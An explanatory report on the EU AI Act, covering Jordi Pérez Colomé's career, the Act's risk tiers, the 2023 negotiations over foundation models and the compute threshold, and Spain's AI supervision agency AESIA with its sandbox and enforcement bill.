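# Jordi Pérez Colomé's reporting on the EU AI Act and Spain's AI supervision agency

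## Who Jordi Pérez Colomé is and what the EU AI Act regulates

Jordi Pérez Colomé is a Spanish journalist who writes about technology for the newspaper El País. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sets duties for companies and public bodies according to how much harm a given use of AI could do. Spain's government represented the member states in the negotiations that settled the text in December 2023. The country's AI supervision agency, AESIA, exists to guarantee safe and ethical use of AI in Spain, according to its *Información Institucional*.

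### From Obamaworld to El País

Pérez Colomé covered international politics before technology. CCCB's *Jordi Pérez Colomé*, a profile the Barcelona cultural centre last updated in March 2022, lists degrees in journalism and Italian philology and a master's in international relations. In 2008 he started Obamaworld, a blog on international politics. Through it he organised what CCCB describes as the first crowdfunding in Spain for journalistic coverage of the Arab Spring revolts. He won the José Manuel Porquet Award for Digital Journalism in 2012 and the Letras Enredadas Prize in 2014.

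He also edited other people's writing. He was deputy director of the cultural review El Ciervo, which he later directed, when Vilà (2011) interviewed him about his third book, *Cómo escribir claro* ("How to write clearly"). He had already published *Adiós, Gongtan* and *En la campaña de Obama*. Pérez Colomé told Vilà that people write more every day in the internet age and are often not clear enough, and that ornate language adds nothing and drives readers away. The interview's headline, *Decir cosas en cada frase es mucho más difícil que enrollarse*, quotes him and means roughly that saying something in every sentence is much harder than rambling on.

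By April 2017 Pérez Colomé was working for El País. That month the magazine Letras Libres (2017) brought him together with Soledad Gallego-Díaz, a former deputy editor of the paper, and Eduardo Suárez, a contributor to the broadcaster Univision, to discuss the state of journalism. In 2022 CCCB described him as a technology reporter for El País and the author of six books. It said he taught at the Carlos III University of Madrid and had previously taught at the University of Barcelona and Pompeu Fabra University.

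Searches in Spanish and English turned up no article on the AI Act or AESIA under Pérez Colomé's byline. They also turned up nothing from El País's website, so they are poor evidence that he never wrote one.

### Reporting and opinion

Even a long article by Pérez Colomé on the Act might reveal little of what he thinks about it, because most of the opinions in a news story belong to the people the reporter quotes. When Vilà interviewed Pérez Colomé, he complained about ornate language, and no reader would attribute that complaint to Vilà. Readers more easily mistake a quoted opinion for the reporter's own when the subject is political and the quotation is strong.

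An El País report of 10 December 2023 on the agreement over the Act shows how this happens. Two of Pérez Colomé's colleagues, Ayuso and Fernández de Lis (2023), wrote it, and the Instituto Humanitas Unisinos in Brazil republished it in Portuguese. Ella Jakubowska of EDRi, a European digital rights group, told them that the law would open the way for all 27 member states to legalise live facial recognition in public. Christina Montgomery, IBM's privacy chief, wanted rules that both protect society and promote innovation. These opinions appeared in El País, but they are Jakubowska's and Montgomery's, not the newspaper's or the reporters'.

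The choice and order of people quoted are harder to interpret. Ayuso and Fernández de Lis quoted Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, first, then Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge of the file, and Parliament's two lead negotiators. Two critics came near the end. The news that day was an agreement made by officials, so quoting them first is weak evidence of deference to Brussels. Quoting two critics and only one company executive is also weak evidence of sympathy with the critics.

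Journalistic habits also shape the choice of sources. *O tecnopesimismo na imprensa escrita espanhola*, a study of the Spanish press, found that large technology companies were the main voices in the debate over AI, while politicians, governments and civil society played little part. It found no systematic differences between the newspapers, although traditional and digital-native outlets differed somewhat in their positions. If most papers rely on the same kind of source, a reporter's use of such sources doesn't show what he believes.

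Ayuso and Fernández de Lis also made judgments in their own voice. They wrote that the agreement left the treatment of emotion recognition unclear, and they found it paradoxical that such a futuristic law should come out of old-fashioned talks behind closed doors. These judgments are narrow, and a reader could not tell from them whether either reporter thought the Act was a good law. The byline is an imperfect guide even here, because the article credits a point next to the emotion recognition remark, about systems that identify people by their walk, to a third colleague, Manuel G. Pascual.

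Opinion writing is much easier to attribute. In an opinion paper for the Barcelona think tank CIDOB, Colomina (2024) argued that governments and companies fail to agree on how to regulate AI because they began debating it while still trying to grasp what AI is. A reader can cite that as Colomina's view of AI regulation. Citing Pérez Colomé in the same way would require a comparable statement in his own voice and under his own name.

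### The Act's risk categories

The Act regulates AI according to its level of risk. The European Commission's 2021 proposal took this risk-based approach, as Presno Linera (2023) explained in *La propuesta de «Ley de Inteligencia Artificial» europea*, and the final law kept it. Colomina gives the usual names of the levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk.

The Act treats social scoring as unacceptable and bans it. Social scoring means rating how trustworthy people are from, for instance, their social behaviour, health or preferences, and then treating them worse because of the score. The ban applies to companies as well as governments. *Entra en vigor la Ley Europea de Inteligencia Artificial* (Wicho, 2024) puts the indiscriminate scraping of images in the same class. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's annual worldwide turnover, whichever is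 higher.

A tool that screens CVs is legal but high-risk. The Act's third annex lists recruitment among the sensitive uses, along with access to education, border control and the administration of justice, presumably because a bad ranking can keep someone from getting a job and the applicant will seldom learn that software produced it. The provider of such a tool therefore has to manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Before selling the product, it also has to complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. For recruitment software the provider carries out this check itself, which is much weaker than an outside inspection. An exemption for narrow procedural tasks would probably cover a program that only spots duplicate applications, but it does not cover programs that profile applicants.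 *El reglamento europeo de IA llega a su aplicación general* (de la Serna, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the protections against AI tools in employment, which gives employers and providers more time than the original law did.

The provider of a customer-service chatbot has a much lighter duty. It must design the chatbot so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. The 2021 proposal already included minimal transparency duties of this sort for chatbots and deepfakes.

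The Act imposes no specific duties for spam filters, so it does not require their makers to register, assess or label them. Other laws still apply, especially data protection law. Breton was referring to low-risk systems like these when he spoke, in the El País report, of innovation without barriers for all low-risk uses.

A single bank could run the CV tool, the chatbot and the spam filter and have different obligations for each, because the Act classifies systems much more by their use than by their underlying technique. If the bank's chatbot starts to interview job applicants and score their answers, it becomes a high-risk system, and the duty to disclose that it is a machine still applies. The rules on emotion recognition also depend on the setting. The Act bans it in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes, and permits it under restrictions in policing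 and migration control. Ayuso and Fernández de Lis saw this as a lack of clarity, but it is at least consistent with a law that regulates settings, though one may doubt that a migrant at a border needs less protection than an office worker.

The scheme works reasonably well for systems with a specific purpose, but a large language model like the one behind ChatGPT has none. One customer may use it to build a CV screener and another to build a spam filter. If legislators classify the model by its most dangerous possible use, nearly every such model becomes high-risk, and its developer has to assess uses it doesn't know about. If they consider only the developer's intended use, the model may escape the high-risk duties, leaving them all to the firm that built the CV screener. That firm may have ten employees and no access to the training data. Contracts could require the developer to share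 the necessary information, but a small customer can't dictate terms to the developer of a leading model. Ayuso and Fernández de Lis reported that the negotiators wanted developers to share important information with these intermediate companies, many of them small and European, and that lawmakers worried most about models whose inner workings are closed to outsiders.

The Commission's 2021 proposal did not address this problem. It defined AI as software that produces outputs such as predictions or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives", and Presno Linera pointed out that it did not mention foundation models, the negotiators' later term for large models that can be adapted to many tasks. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 used the phrase "explicit or implicit objectives" instead and added a definition of foundation models. After the agreement, the Centro Europeo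 del Consumidor en España's *Acuerdo europeo sobre las primeras normas del mundo sobre inteligencia artificial* (2023) listed rules for the most powerful of these models among the main additions to the proposal. The final Act calls foundation models general-purpose AI models and sets separate duties for them, alongside the four risk levels.

### How a Commission proposal becomes law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes almost all EU laws, though others can press it to act. In October 2017 the European Council, where the member states' heads of government meet, asked the Commission for a European approach to AI. The Commission published a coordinated plan in December 2018 and a white paper in February 2020. Parliament passed resolutions on AI ethics, liability and intellectual property in October 2020, and the Commission formally proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021.

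The text then goes to the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, and each works out its own version. In the Council of the EU, which is a different body from the European Council, ministers represent the national governments. The Council published its position on the AI Act on 6 December 2022. It had narrowed the definition of AI to systems that use machine learning or approaches based on logic and knowledge, to exclude ordinary software, and had lengthened the list of bans. Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023 and lengthened the list further.

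The proposal becomes law only if Parliament and the Council approve the same text. They work it out in trilogues, closed meetings where their negotiators go through the articles one by one. The Commission, which wrote the draft, attends as a mediator. The Council presidency, which passes to another member state every six months, negotiates for all the governments. It drafts compromises and consults the other governments on them, but it cannot commit the Council alone. Approval normally takes at least 15 of the 27 member states (55%), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Four or more states with over 35% of the population can block a text, so a presidency that concedes too much to Parliament may lose the Council's approval.

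This double role makes it difficult for outsiders to tell what the presiding country wants for itself. Carmela Troncoso, a privacy engineer and the other critic in the El País report, said it was sad that Spain had been behind some of the law's most worrying proposals. Spain held the presidency at the time, so a proposal it made could have been its own preference or a concession to keep other governments' support, and her remark alone does not show which.

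A successful trilogue ends in a provisional agreement, which the press tends to report as the birth of the law. The Council of the EU was more careful in *EU AI-Act* (2023), its press release of 9 December 2023, which announced that the presidency and Parliament's negotiators had reached a provisional agreement on a draft. Formal votes still had to follow, and the dates of the later steps are easy to mix up. Pérez-Llorca's *La primera regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial ya está aquí* (2024), a law firm's guide, gives 13 March 2024 as the date the EU adopted the Act. That was the day of Parliament's vote, and the Council did not approve the Act until 21 May. Wicho gave 13 June as the date of publication. The regulation bears that date, but it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July and entered into force twenty days later.

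After the Act entered into force, its parts began to apply in stages. As a regulation, it binds companies without national laws to transpose it, but member states have to appoint authorities to enforce it. The bans on eight practices applied first, from February 2025, but de la Torre (2026), in *Europa ya puede multar por estos ocho usos prohibidos*, dated the start of their effective supervision and enforcement to 2 August 2026.

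## The dispute over foundation models and the December 2023 agreement

The AI Act came close to failing over foundation models, which the Commission's 2021 proposal did not mention. In *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, Genna (2024) wrote that the issue could have prevented a deal right up to the end. Negotiators disagreed about whether the companies that develop these models should have their own legal duties or only a voluntary code. France, Germany and Italy came out against legal duties in November 2023, when Spain had less than two months left in its Council presidency.

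### Parliament's draft and the Spanish tiers

The member states had been moving towards regulation for two years, according to Kohn and van Neerven's *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (2023). In 2021 the Slovenian presidency proposed regulating general-purpose AI only when someone sold or used it for a purpose the Act covered. The French presidency then extended some duties to systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes, and the Czech presidency wanted those systems to meet all the high-risk requirements. According to *General purpose AI models* (2024), a guide by the law firm CMS, regulating intended use alone seemed insufficient after the success of generative AI.

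Parliament went further in June 2023 with a new Article 28b, which imposed duties on every developer of a foundation model, whatever the model's risk category. Bas, Salinas and colleagues wrote in *The EU AI Act* that concern about extreme risks from very capable systems had by then compelled legislators to adapt their drafts. Commissioner Thierry Breton wanted to hold the first trilogue on the night of Parliament's vote. He said in La Nación's *La Eurocámara aprueba negociar la primera ley sobre inteligencia artificial del mundo* (2023) that he was counting on the coming Spanish presidency.

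By 24 October the negotiators seemed close to a compromise. Parliament gave up its plan to apply the same rules to all foundation models, and the stricter duties would apply only to the most powerful ones, most of which came from companies outside Europe. The Spanish presidency put this into a draft on 5 November. Every developer would have to document what its model could and could not do and prove that it complied with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to register them in an EU database, assess their systemic risks and accept audits.

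Two days later the presidency proposed a supervisor. Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) summarises the plan, under which the Commission alone would investigate breaches of certain duties and could demand access to a model. "Red teams", which act as attackers, would also test the most powerful models.

Nobody had yet agreed which models counted as the most powerful. The Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. Parliament wanted them in the Act itself, because it thought legislators should make such an important decision.

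### Three governments object

At a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working group on 9 November, several governments, above all those of France, Germany and Italy, opposed any regulation of foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended a meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Kohn and van Neerven describe both events as part of one meeting, but Parliament has no seat in the Council's working groups, so its representatives presumably ended a separate meeting between the institutions.

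They attribute the change of mind to pressure from national AI companies, particularly the French start-up Mistral and Aleph Alpha, a German competitor of OpenAI that had recently secured $500 million in funding commitments. The three countries have about 47% of the EU's population, so they needed only one more government, however small, to block the law in the Council, and Spain could not count on outvoting them.

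The Commission offered a compromise on 19 November. It kept the tiers but weakened the duties, and it replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". Developers would write a document called a model card describing how each model works. Models with systemic risk would need additional monitoring, and the Commission proposed to identify them at first by the computing power used in training. The text provided for non-binding codes of practice, without sanctions. Negotiators discussed it on 21 November and did not agree, but it became the new basis for the talks.

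Business groups were lobbying at the same time. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement* (2023), which the digital industry trade association issued on 23 November, named foundation models as one of two remaining sticking points and asked legislators to give European AI "a fighting chance". The Portuguese business confederation CIP published a milder *Joint letter from European industry players* (2023), whose signatories supported the Act's overall aims and asked the Spanish presidency, among others, for proportionate rules.

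Spain's revised compromise still lacked French, German and Italian support when the member states' ambassadors prepared to discuss it on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. Four days later Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, told a meeting of EU ministers, "We have aligned our positions". Eunews' *Spanish presidency wants to close the European AI Act trilogues today* (2023) quotes her but describes the three countries' resistance as the real hurdle. Artigas may have won more room to negotiate from them in private. She also had reason to sound confident, since Parliament could exploit an open split among the governments the next day.

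### Codes of conduct or binding duties

The first argument for codes of conduct was that binding rules could slow European developers just as they were starting to catch up. OpenAI, Meta and Google had far more money, data and computing power than Mistral or Aleph Alpha, and the cost of documentation, testing and lawyers doesn't shrink in proportion to a company's size.

This is a good objection to Parliament's June draft, which covered every foundation model, but a much weaker one to the Spanish tiers. Under the tiers, a small developer would mostly have to write documentation and respect copyright, while the expensive duties would fall on the leading companies, few of them European. Supporters of codes could fairly reply that Mistral hoped to become a leading company itself and would face the heavier duties just as it succeeded, but by then it would presumably have more money to pay for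 them.

DIGITALEUROPE supported the competitiveness case with two figures. Only 8% of European companies used AI, against a Commission target of 75% for 2030, and barely 3% of the world's AI "unicorns", start-ups worth over a billion dollars, came from the EU. Europe was plainly behind, but the figures are poor evidence about the effect of duties on developers, because those duties did not yet exist. Most of the companies in the 8% would be customers of model developers, and customers might adopt AI more readily if someone had tested it first.

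A second argument was that the Act regulates uses, and a model does not harm job applicants until someone uses it to screen them. Rules for the model itself would therefore undermine the Act's risk-based approach and create what Kohn and van Neerven, describing this view, call a "regulation within regulation". A developer's tests also cannot reveal every problem. For example, whether a CV screener treats older applicants unfairly depends partly on the instructions and data that the employer adds.

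Supporters of binding duties answered that some faults are in the model before any customer uses it. If a cleverly phrased request can get a model to give usable help with a cyberattack, every product built on that model may have the same weakness. Only the developer has full access to the model and its training data and can correct the fault once for everybody. Customers testing the model separately would spend more in total and probably find fewer faults.

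A code of conduct could include the same tests. Developers have commercial reasons to carry them out, since a scandal drives customers away, and they can revise a code faster than the EU can amend a law. But a test may delay a release by two months when a competitor is about to launch. Under a voluntary code, the company can skip the test and risk only some damage to its reputation if someone finds out. The fierce competition that supporters of codes stressed is a reason to trust voluntary promises less. The argument for binding duties seems stronger for faults that only the developer can find. It is much weaker for harms that depend on how a customer uses the model, where the Act's rules on high-risk uses already apply.

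### The agreement of 6 to 8 December

The last trilogue started at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December and broke off at 1 p.m. on Thursday. Agence Europe reported that the negotiators resolved the dispute over foundation models in those 22 hours. According to Bloomberg Law's *Europe Puts Stake in the Ground With First Pact to Regulate AI* (2023), some of them dozed off, and the coffee machine broke from overuse. The negotiators were also short of time. Belgium would take over the presidency in January, and with European elections due in June, Kohn and van Neerven put the practical deadline for an agreement at around February.

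The negotiators chose binding duties, with stricter ones for models that pose systemic risk. The codes that Paris, Berlin and Rome had wanted as a substitute for the law became a way for developers of the riskiest models to comply with it. Agence Europe concluded that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. It did prevail over self-regulation, but the agreement resembles the Spanish draft of 5 November more than Article 28b, because Parliament had already accepted the tiers in October.

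The talks resumed at 9 a.m. on Friday because Breton did not want a long weekend break, which would have given lobbyists more time. They ended shortly before midnight, after about 37 hours in all. *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2024), like many accounts, dates the deal to 9 December.

Friday's session was mostly about bans and police use. The hardest subject was real-time biometric identification in public places, where software compares the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. *Una doble historia de la inteligencia artificial* (de Marcos Fernández, 2024) explains that members of Parliament wanted an absolute ban, while governments wanted to permit it for national security. This dispute was probably harder to settle by compromise than the one over models. The tiers for models gave each side part of what it wanted, but a ban with exceptions requires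 agreement on every exception, including which crimes justify a search, who authorises it and what the police may do when there is no time to ask. The governments were also bargaining over the powers of their own police forces.

Parliament gave up the absolute ban on real-time identification, so police may use it to search for victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. The Council also secured an exemption for military systems, including those that contractors operate, and an emergency procedure that lets police use a high-risk tool before it passes its conformity assessment. Parliament kept other bans, including bans on systems that infer a person's religion or sexual orientation from biometric data and on some forms of predictive policing.

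In their El País report, Ayuso and Fernández de Lis gave a court order as an example of the safeguards. The final Act is looser. An independent administrative authority can also authorise a search, and in urgent cases the police can start first and apply for authorisation within 24 hours. The Act allows but does not require member states to permit such searches, so the campaigner Ella Jakubowska's warning that all 27 could legalise the practice was correct.

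Spain spoke for the Council in these talks, and Eunews described Artigas as its rotating chair. She had to defend a position on models that three large governments disliked and one on policing that Parliament disliked. The Council gave way on models on Thursday, and Parliament gave way on policing on Friday. That sequence is consistent with a trade but doesn't prove there was one, and the talks took place behind closed doors. Artigas called the agreement "a historical achievement".

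Genna writes that uncertainty over the foundation-model rules lasted until the member states' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024. Parliament then passed it in March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

### The duties of developers

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. It must also give companies that build on its model the information they need to understand what the model can do and where it fails, so a small firm building a CV screener on someone else's model no longer depends entirely on its contract to get that information.

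Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to provoke unwanted output), and assess and reduce the systemic risks they find. They must report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. The December agreement also required them to report on energy efficiency, but the final Act places energy consumption in the ordinary technical documentation.

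Agence Europe wrote that open-source models would be exempt unless they posed systemic risk or formed part of a high-risk system. The exemption in the final Act is narrower. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation duties, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content.

### The 10^25 threshold

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic calculations. The threshold is a total, regardless of how fast the computers run, so Agence Europe was mistaken in describing it as a computing speed of "10 yottaflops". A cluster that performs 10^19 useful operations a second reaches the threshold in about twelve days, and a cluster a tenth as fast needs nearly four months.

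A simple formula gives a fair estimate of the total for most language models:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter.

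Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations. That is 63% of the threshold, so the presumption does not apply. With 400 billion parameters and the same number of tokens, the total is 3.6 × 10^25, more than three times the threshold. At 15 trillion tokens, a model reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model would also reach it if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens, so the number of parameters alone does not determine whether the presumption applies.

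Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. For these models, the formula uses the number of active parameters, not the total. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion per token, its training would take 3.6 × 10^24 operations, well below the threshold.

Training computation is a rough proxy for what a model can do, and a worse one for the harm it may cause. Better methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of capable models. Developers can also improve results without adding to the training total by training a small model on a large one's answers or letting a model reason for longer before it replies. The calculation leaves out the number of users and the subject matter of the training data. A small model that specialises in biology could be more dangerous than a much larger one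 that is good at conversation. A wasteful training run, meanwhile, can exceed the threshold and still produce a mediocre model.

The threshold's advantage is that a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, whereas nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. The law also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users, and lets the provider of a model above it argue that the model poses no such risk. The result is roughly a compromise in the autumn's dispute over who should define the most powerful models, since Parliament got a number in the law and the Commission can change it.

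### Artigas's later views

Artigas, then co-chair of the United Nations' advisory body on AI, defended the Act at an industry conference in September 2024. She argued in Newsbook's *Hay que garantizar que los beneficios de la IA impacten en todo* (2024) that the law creates certainty and that more than 60 countries, including China and the United States, had followed Europe's path. The American example is doubtful because President Biden signed his much narrower executive order on AI in October 2023, before the EU had an agreement. The Commission's 2021 proposal may have influenced other governments, but that is a weaker claim than hers.

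Two years later she was more critical of the companies. In *La IA se ha caído de un guindo*, an opinion article published in elDiario.es on 14 September, Artigas (2026) argues that the AI industry had known about its own risks for years and had spent that time avoiding supervision. The title, literally "AI has fallen out of a cherry tree", is a Spanish idiom about naivety that she evidently means sarcastically.

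The 2023 dispute offers some support for the charge about supervision. Mistral and Aleph Alpha resisted binding rules, and three governments backed them. But the industry was not united. The signatories of the letter that CIP published supported the Act's aims, and Ayuso and Fernández de Lis reported that the main companies behind current models had promised to respect the law. The dispute is much weaker evidence that companies knew of the risks and claimed ignorance, because the objections of November 2023 were mostly about competition. Artigas also negotiated the duties that some of these companies opposed, so she is an informed but hardly neutral witness.

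## Spain's supervision agency and the application of the AI Act

Spain started to set up an AI supervisor while the AI Act was still a proposal. In September 2022, ESMARTCITY (2022), a Spanish trade site, reported that the government wanted to be the first in the EU with such an authority and that the year's budget included €5 million to launch it. The agency, AESIA, now has a director, an office and a few dozen staff. Its power to impose fines under the Act depends on a bill that the government approved for submission to Congress on 26 May 2026.

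### From A Coruña's candidacy to a working office

The government chose A Coruña as the agency's seat in December 2022 from 16 candidates, after a consultative commission backed the city unanimously. ESMARTCITY (2022) reported that the choice was meant to spread public bodies around the country, attract skilled workers to Galicia and counter depopulation. These are common reasons for siting a public office, but they have little to do with how easily an agency can hire people who can audit AI systems.

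On 22 August 2023 the Council of Ministers approved the *estatuto* of AESIA, its founding rules, by royal decree. Ten months later, in June 2024, the government appointed Ignasi Belda as director and, as La Moncloa (2024) announced, signed an agreement with A Coruña's city council to use La Terraza, a well-known local building, as the headquarters. The first employees joined that summer. La Terraza needed building work, so the staff moved into temporary rooms in the Casa de Veeduría. They were there by 14 February 2025, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *The AESIA begins its on-site activity in the city of A Coruña* (2025).

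AESIA (2025) put its staff at around 30 on 1 August 2025. That December, Alberto Gago, who began his career at the European Commission, replaced Belda. In *Alberto Gago, new director of the Spanish Agency for Artificial Intelligence Supervision* (2025), the ministry forecast that the staff would reach 55 in the next quarter. The €5 million of 2022 was start-up money, so it is a poor guide to the agency's running costs.

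Even 55 people would be a small staff for AESIA's work. The agency takes part in about 20 EU working groups, and in 2025 it sent the maximum number of participants the EU allows. Those groups alone could occupy a good share of 30 employees.

### Advice, inspections and fines

AESIA can give advice without a new law. By December 2025, its citizen mailbox had received more than 500 queries. The agency also publishes guides to the Act. The first covers the risk levels, the companies that have duties and the system of market surveillance.

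AESIA's power to inspect is less certain. Its *Información Institucional* lists inspection and sanctions among its functions, as if both were already in place. But in August 2025, one day before the EU's deadline for member states to name their authorities, the agency wrote that it "will be designated" as Spain's main market surveillance authority. Such authorities check whether AI systems obey the Act. The 2026 bill contains the designation.

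AESIA also wrote that it was already monitoring possible prohibited systems in the Spanish market. An agency can do some of this without special powers, for example by reading public documentation or trying out a product that anyone can buy. A market surveillance authority can also demand technical files and training data, and order a product off the market. Without that status, AESIA probably has to rely on companies to share internal documents voluntarily.

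AESIA needs the bill to become law before it can impose fines. Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana* (2026) cites Law 40/2015, under which only a norm with the rank of a law can define infringements and set penalties. The decree of August 2023 ranks below a law, so it cannot do either. The AI Act does not fill the gap, even though EU regulations bind directly, because it mostly sets maximum fines and leaves the detailed rules on penalties to each member state. De la Torre's summer headline, that Europe could now fine companies for eight prohibited uses, was therefore premature for AESIA.

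The government approved a first draft of the bill on 11 March 2025 and took more than 14 months to approve the final one. As an organic law, it needs an absolute majority in Congress (176 of 350 seats), which the governing parties don't have on their own. The ministry still called the text a bill on 12 June 2026, and the bill's progress since then is unclear.

If it passes, the bill will divide supervision by sector. The authorities that already oversee machinery, toys, vehicles and medical devices will also oversee the AI in them. AESIA will be the main supervisor of systems outside product law, such as those used in employment, education and biometrics, though the data protection agency (AEPD) and the General Council of the Judiciary will supervise some of them, depending on the field. The fines for the worst infringements match the Act's maximum, while those for the mildest go up to €500,000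 or 0.5% of turnover. Companies can reduce a fine by paying promptly or correcting the fault.

The bill goes beyond the Act on the state's own AI. It provides for an inventory of the systems that the central government uses in administrative procedures, including those that are not high-risk, and a new post of AI delegate to advise on projects and contracts. Both need a further royal decree to take effect.

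### Spain's claim to be first

The government has called AESIA the first body of its type in Europe. Agence Europe's *Spain's Council of Ministers gives go-ahead* (2023) reported that no other member state had set up such a structure, and the European Commission's *Headquarters of the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence* also describes it as the first of its kind.

This claim is correct about the founding of a dedicated agency but much weaker about enforcement. Denmark passed a law naming its authorities in May 2025 and Italy did so that September, both giving the job to existing bodies. Spain had created a new agency years before either law, but its own bill had not yet reached Congress.

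The government's other claim concerns the regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme in which companies test their systems against the rules. Spain and the Commission presented the pilot in Brussels on 27 June 2022. ESMARTCITY (2022) described its purpose as working out good practices for the future Act, which they expected to apply in about two years. Finding participants took longer than that, and Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2025) announced a provisional selection of 12 high-risk systems in April 2025.

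Spain's first AI sandbox received 44 applications, according to the ministry's *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Participants first received training and advice on their legal duties, then analysed and adapted their systems, and finally got help with compliance. Eleven of the 12 systems had completed the programme when it closed on 12 June 2026.

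Eleven systems is a small number for a project that began four years earlier. The technical guides it produced may be more useful, since any company can read them and the European standards for high-risk systems were still missing. But the sandbox is weak evidence that AESIA can supervise a market. The secretariat of state for digitalisation promoted the scheme, and AESIA collaborated. The participants also volunteered before the high-risk duties applied to anyone, whereas a supervisor has the harder job of finding companies that would never volunteer.

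AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, had criticised the plan before the agency existed. In *What to expect from Europe's first AI oversight agency* (2023), it called the plan very industry-friendly, with little space for civil society.

AESIA belongs to the ministry that promotes Spanish AI companies, and La Moncloa wrote in 2024 that the agency must carry out the national AI strategy. Government slides from the same month, *AESIA* (2024), describe it as central to getting the benefits of AI while minimising the risks. These two aims will sometimes conflict, for instance when AESIA has to decide whether to fine a start-up that the ministry has just praised. The AI Act requires national authorities to work independently and impartially, and a supervisor inside a ministry has to show this more convincingly than one outside.

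The government's usual reply is that the conflict does not exist. At the sandbox's closing event María González Veracruz, the secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, said that regulation was no brake on innovation and could make companies more competitive by creating trust. Belda took a similarly confident line in MAPFRE Global Risks' *Ignasi Belda, director of AESIA* (2026), whose headline quotes him as saying that Spain is designing AI governance in Europe. (The insurer's magazine dated the interview 22 January 2026, after Gago had taken over.)

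This addresses the concerns of companies that fear regulation, but not the complaint about civil society. The bill comes closer to addressing that complaint. It requires authorities responsible for fundamental rights to take part in every sandbox, and the ministry says it added the measures on the state's own AI because many people had asked for them in the public consultation. However, rights authorities are public bodies, and including them does not give campaigners a role in the sandboxes.

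Hidalgo (2026), who directs AI at the business association Adigital, argued in *Qué es un 'sandbox', la infraestructura que Europa necesita* for a permanent, EU-wide system of sandboxes. Hidalgo says this would improve the support companies get without relaxing the rules. That seems possible if sandboxes have their own staff. But if the same 55 people run the sandboxes and carry out inspections, more support for companies that volunteer will probably mean fewer checks on all the others.

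### The calendar and the Digital Omnibus

The Act's duties begin in stages, and the EU has already moved two of the dates:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models; deadline for states to name their authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties; the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
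| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and border control (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as toys (originally 2 August 2027) |

The two postponements come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025. *Proposal for a Regulation as regards the simplification of the implementation* (Rubio, 2025), a briefing for the law firm Pérez-Llorca, lists more flexible timing first among the package's five main changes. The Commission had wanted the high-risk duties to start once standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. The final version makes those the fixed start dates.

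The EU institutions reached an agreement on 7 May 2026 but had little time to adopt it before the high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August. Fierro Rodríguez (2026), in *Ya llegó la vigencia del Ómnibus Digital sobre Inteligencia Artificial*, wrote on 27 July that the package was in force, and on 1 August de la Serna treated the postponement as settled.

Fierro Rodríguez objects to calling the reform a moratorium. The objection is fair for the Act as a whole, since the bans, the transparency duties and the rules for general-purpose models continue. But for people whose job applications are ranked by software, the reform is closer to a moratorium, because they must wait another 16 months for the protections that concern them most.

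The best argument for delay is that companies could not know exactly what to do. A provider has to show that its system is accurate, robust and open to human oversight, and technical standards are supposed to turn those requirements into tests. Spain's ministry offered its sandbox guides as a reference until the standards arrived, tacitly admitting that they were late. A company that guessed wrong might have had to repeat expensive work. Many national authorities, including Spain's, were not ready either.

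The argument against delay is that it postpones protections for the people affected by 16 months and increases the number of systems that may escape the high-risk duties. Under a transitional rule, high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin fall under them only if their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and get a longer deadline. A hiring tool that a company starts selling to private employers in 2027 could therefore stay outside the duties for years. The delay also gives companies a reason to launch systems before the duties begin and change them little afterwards.

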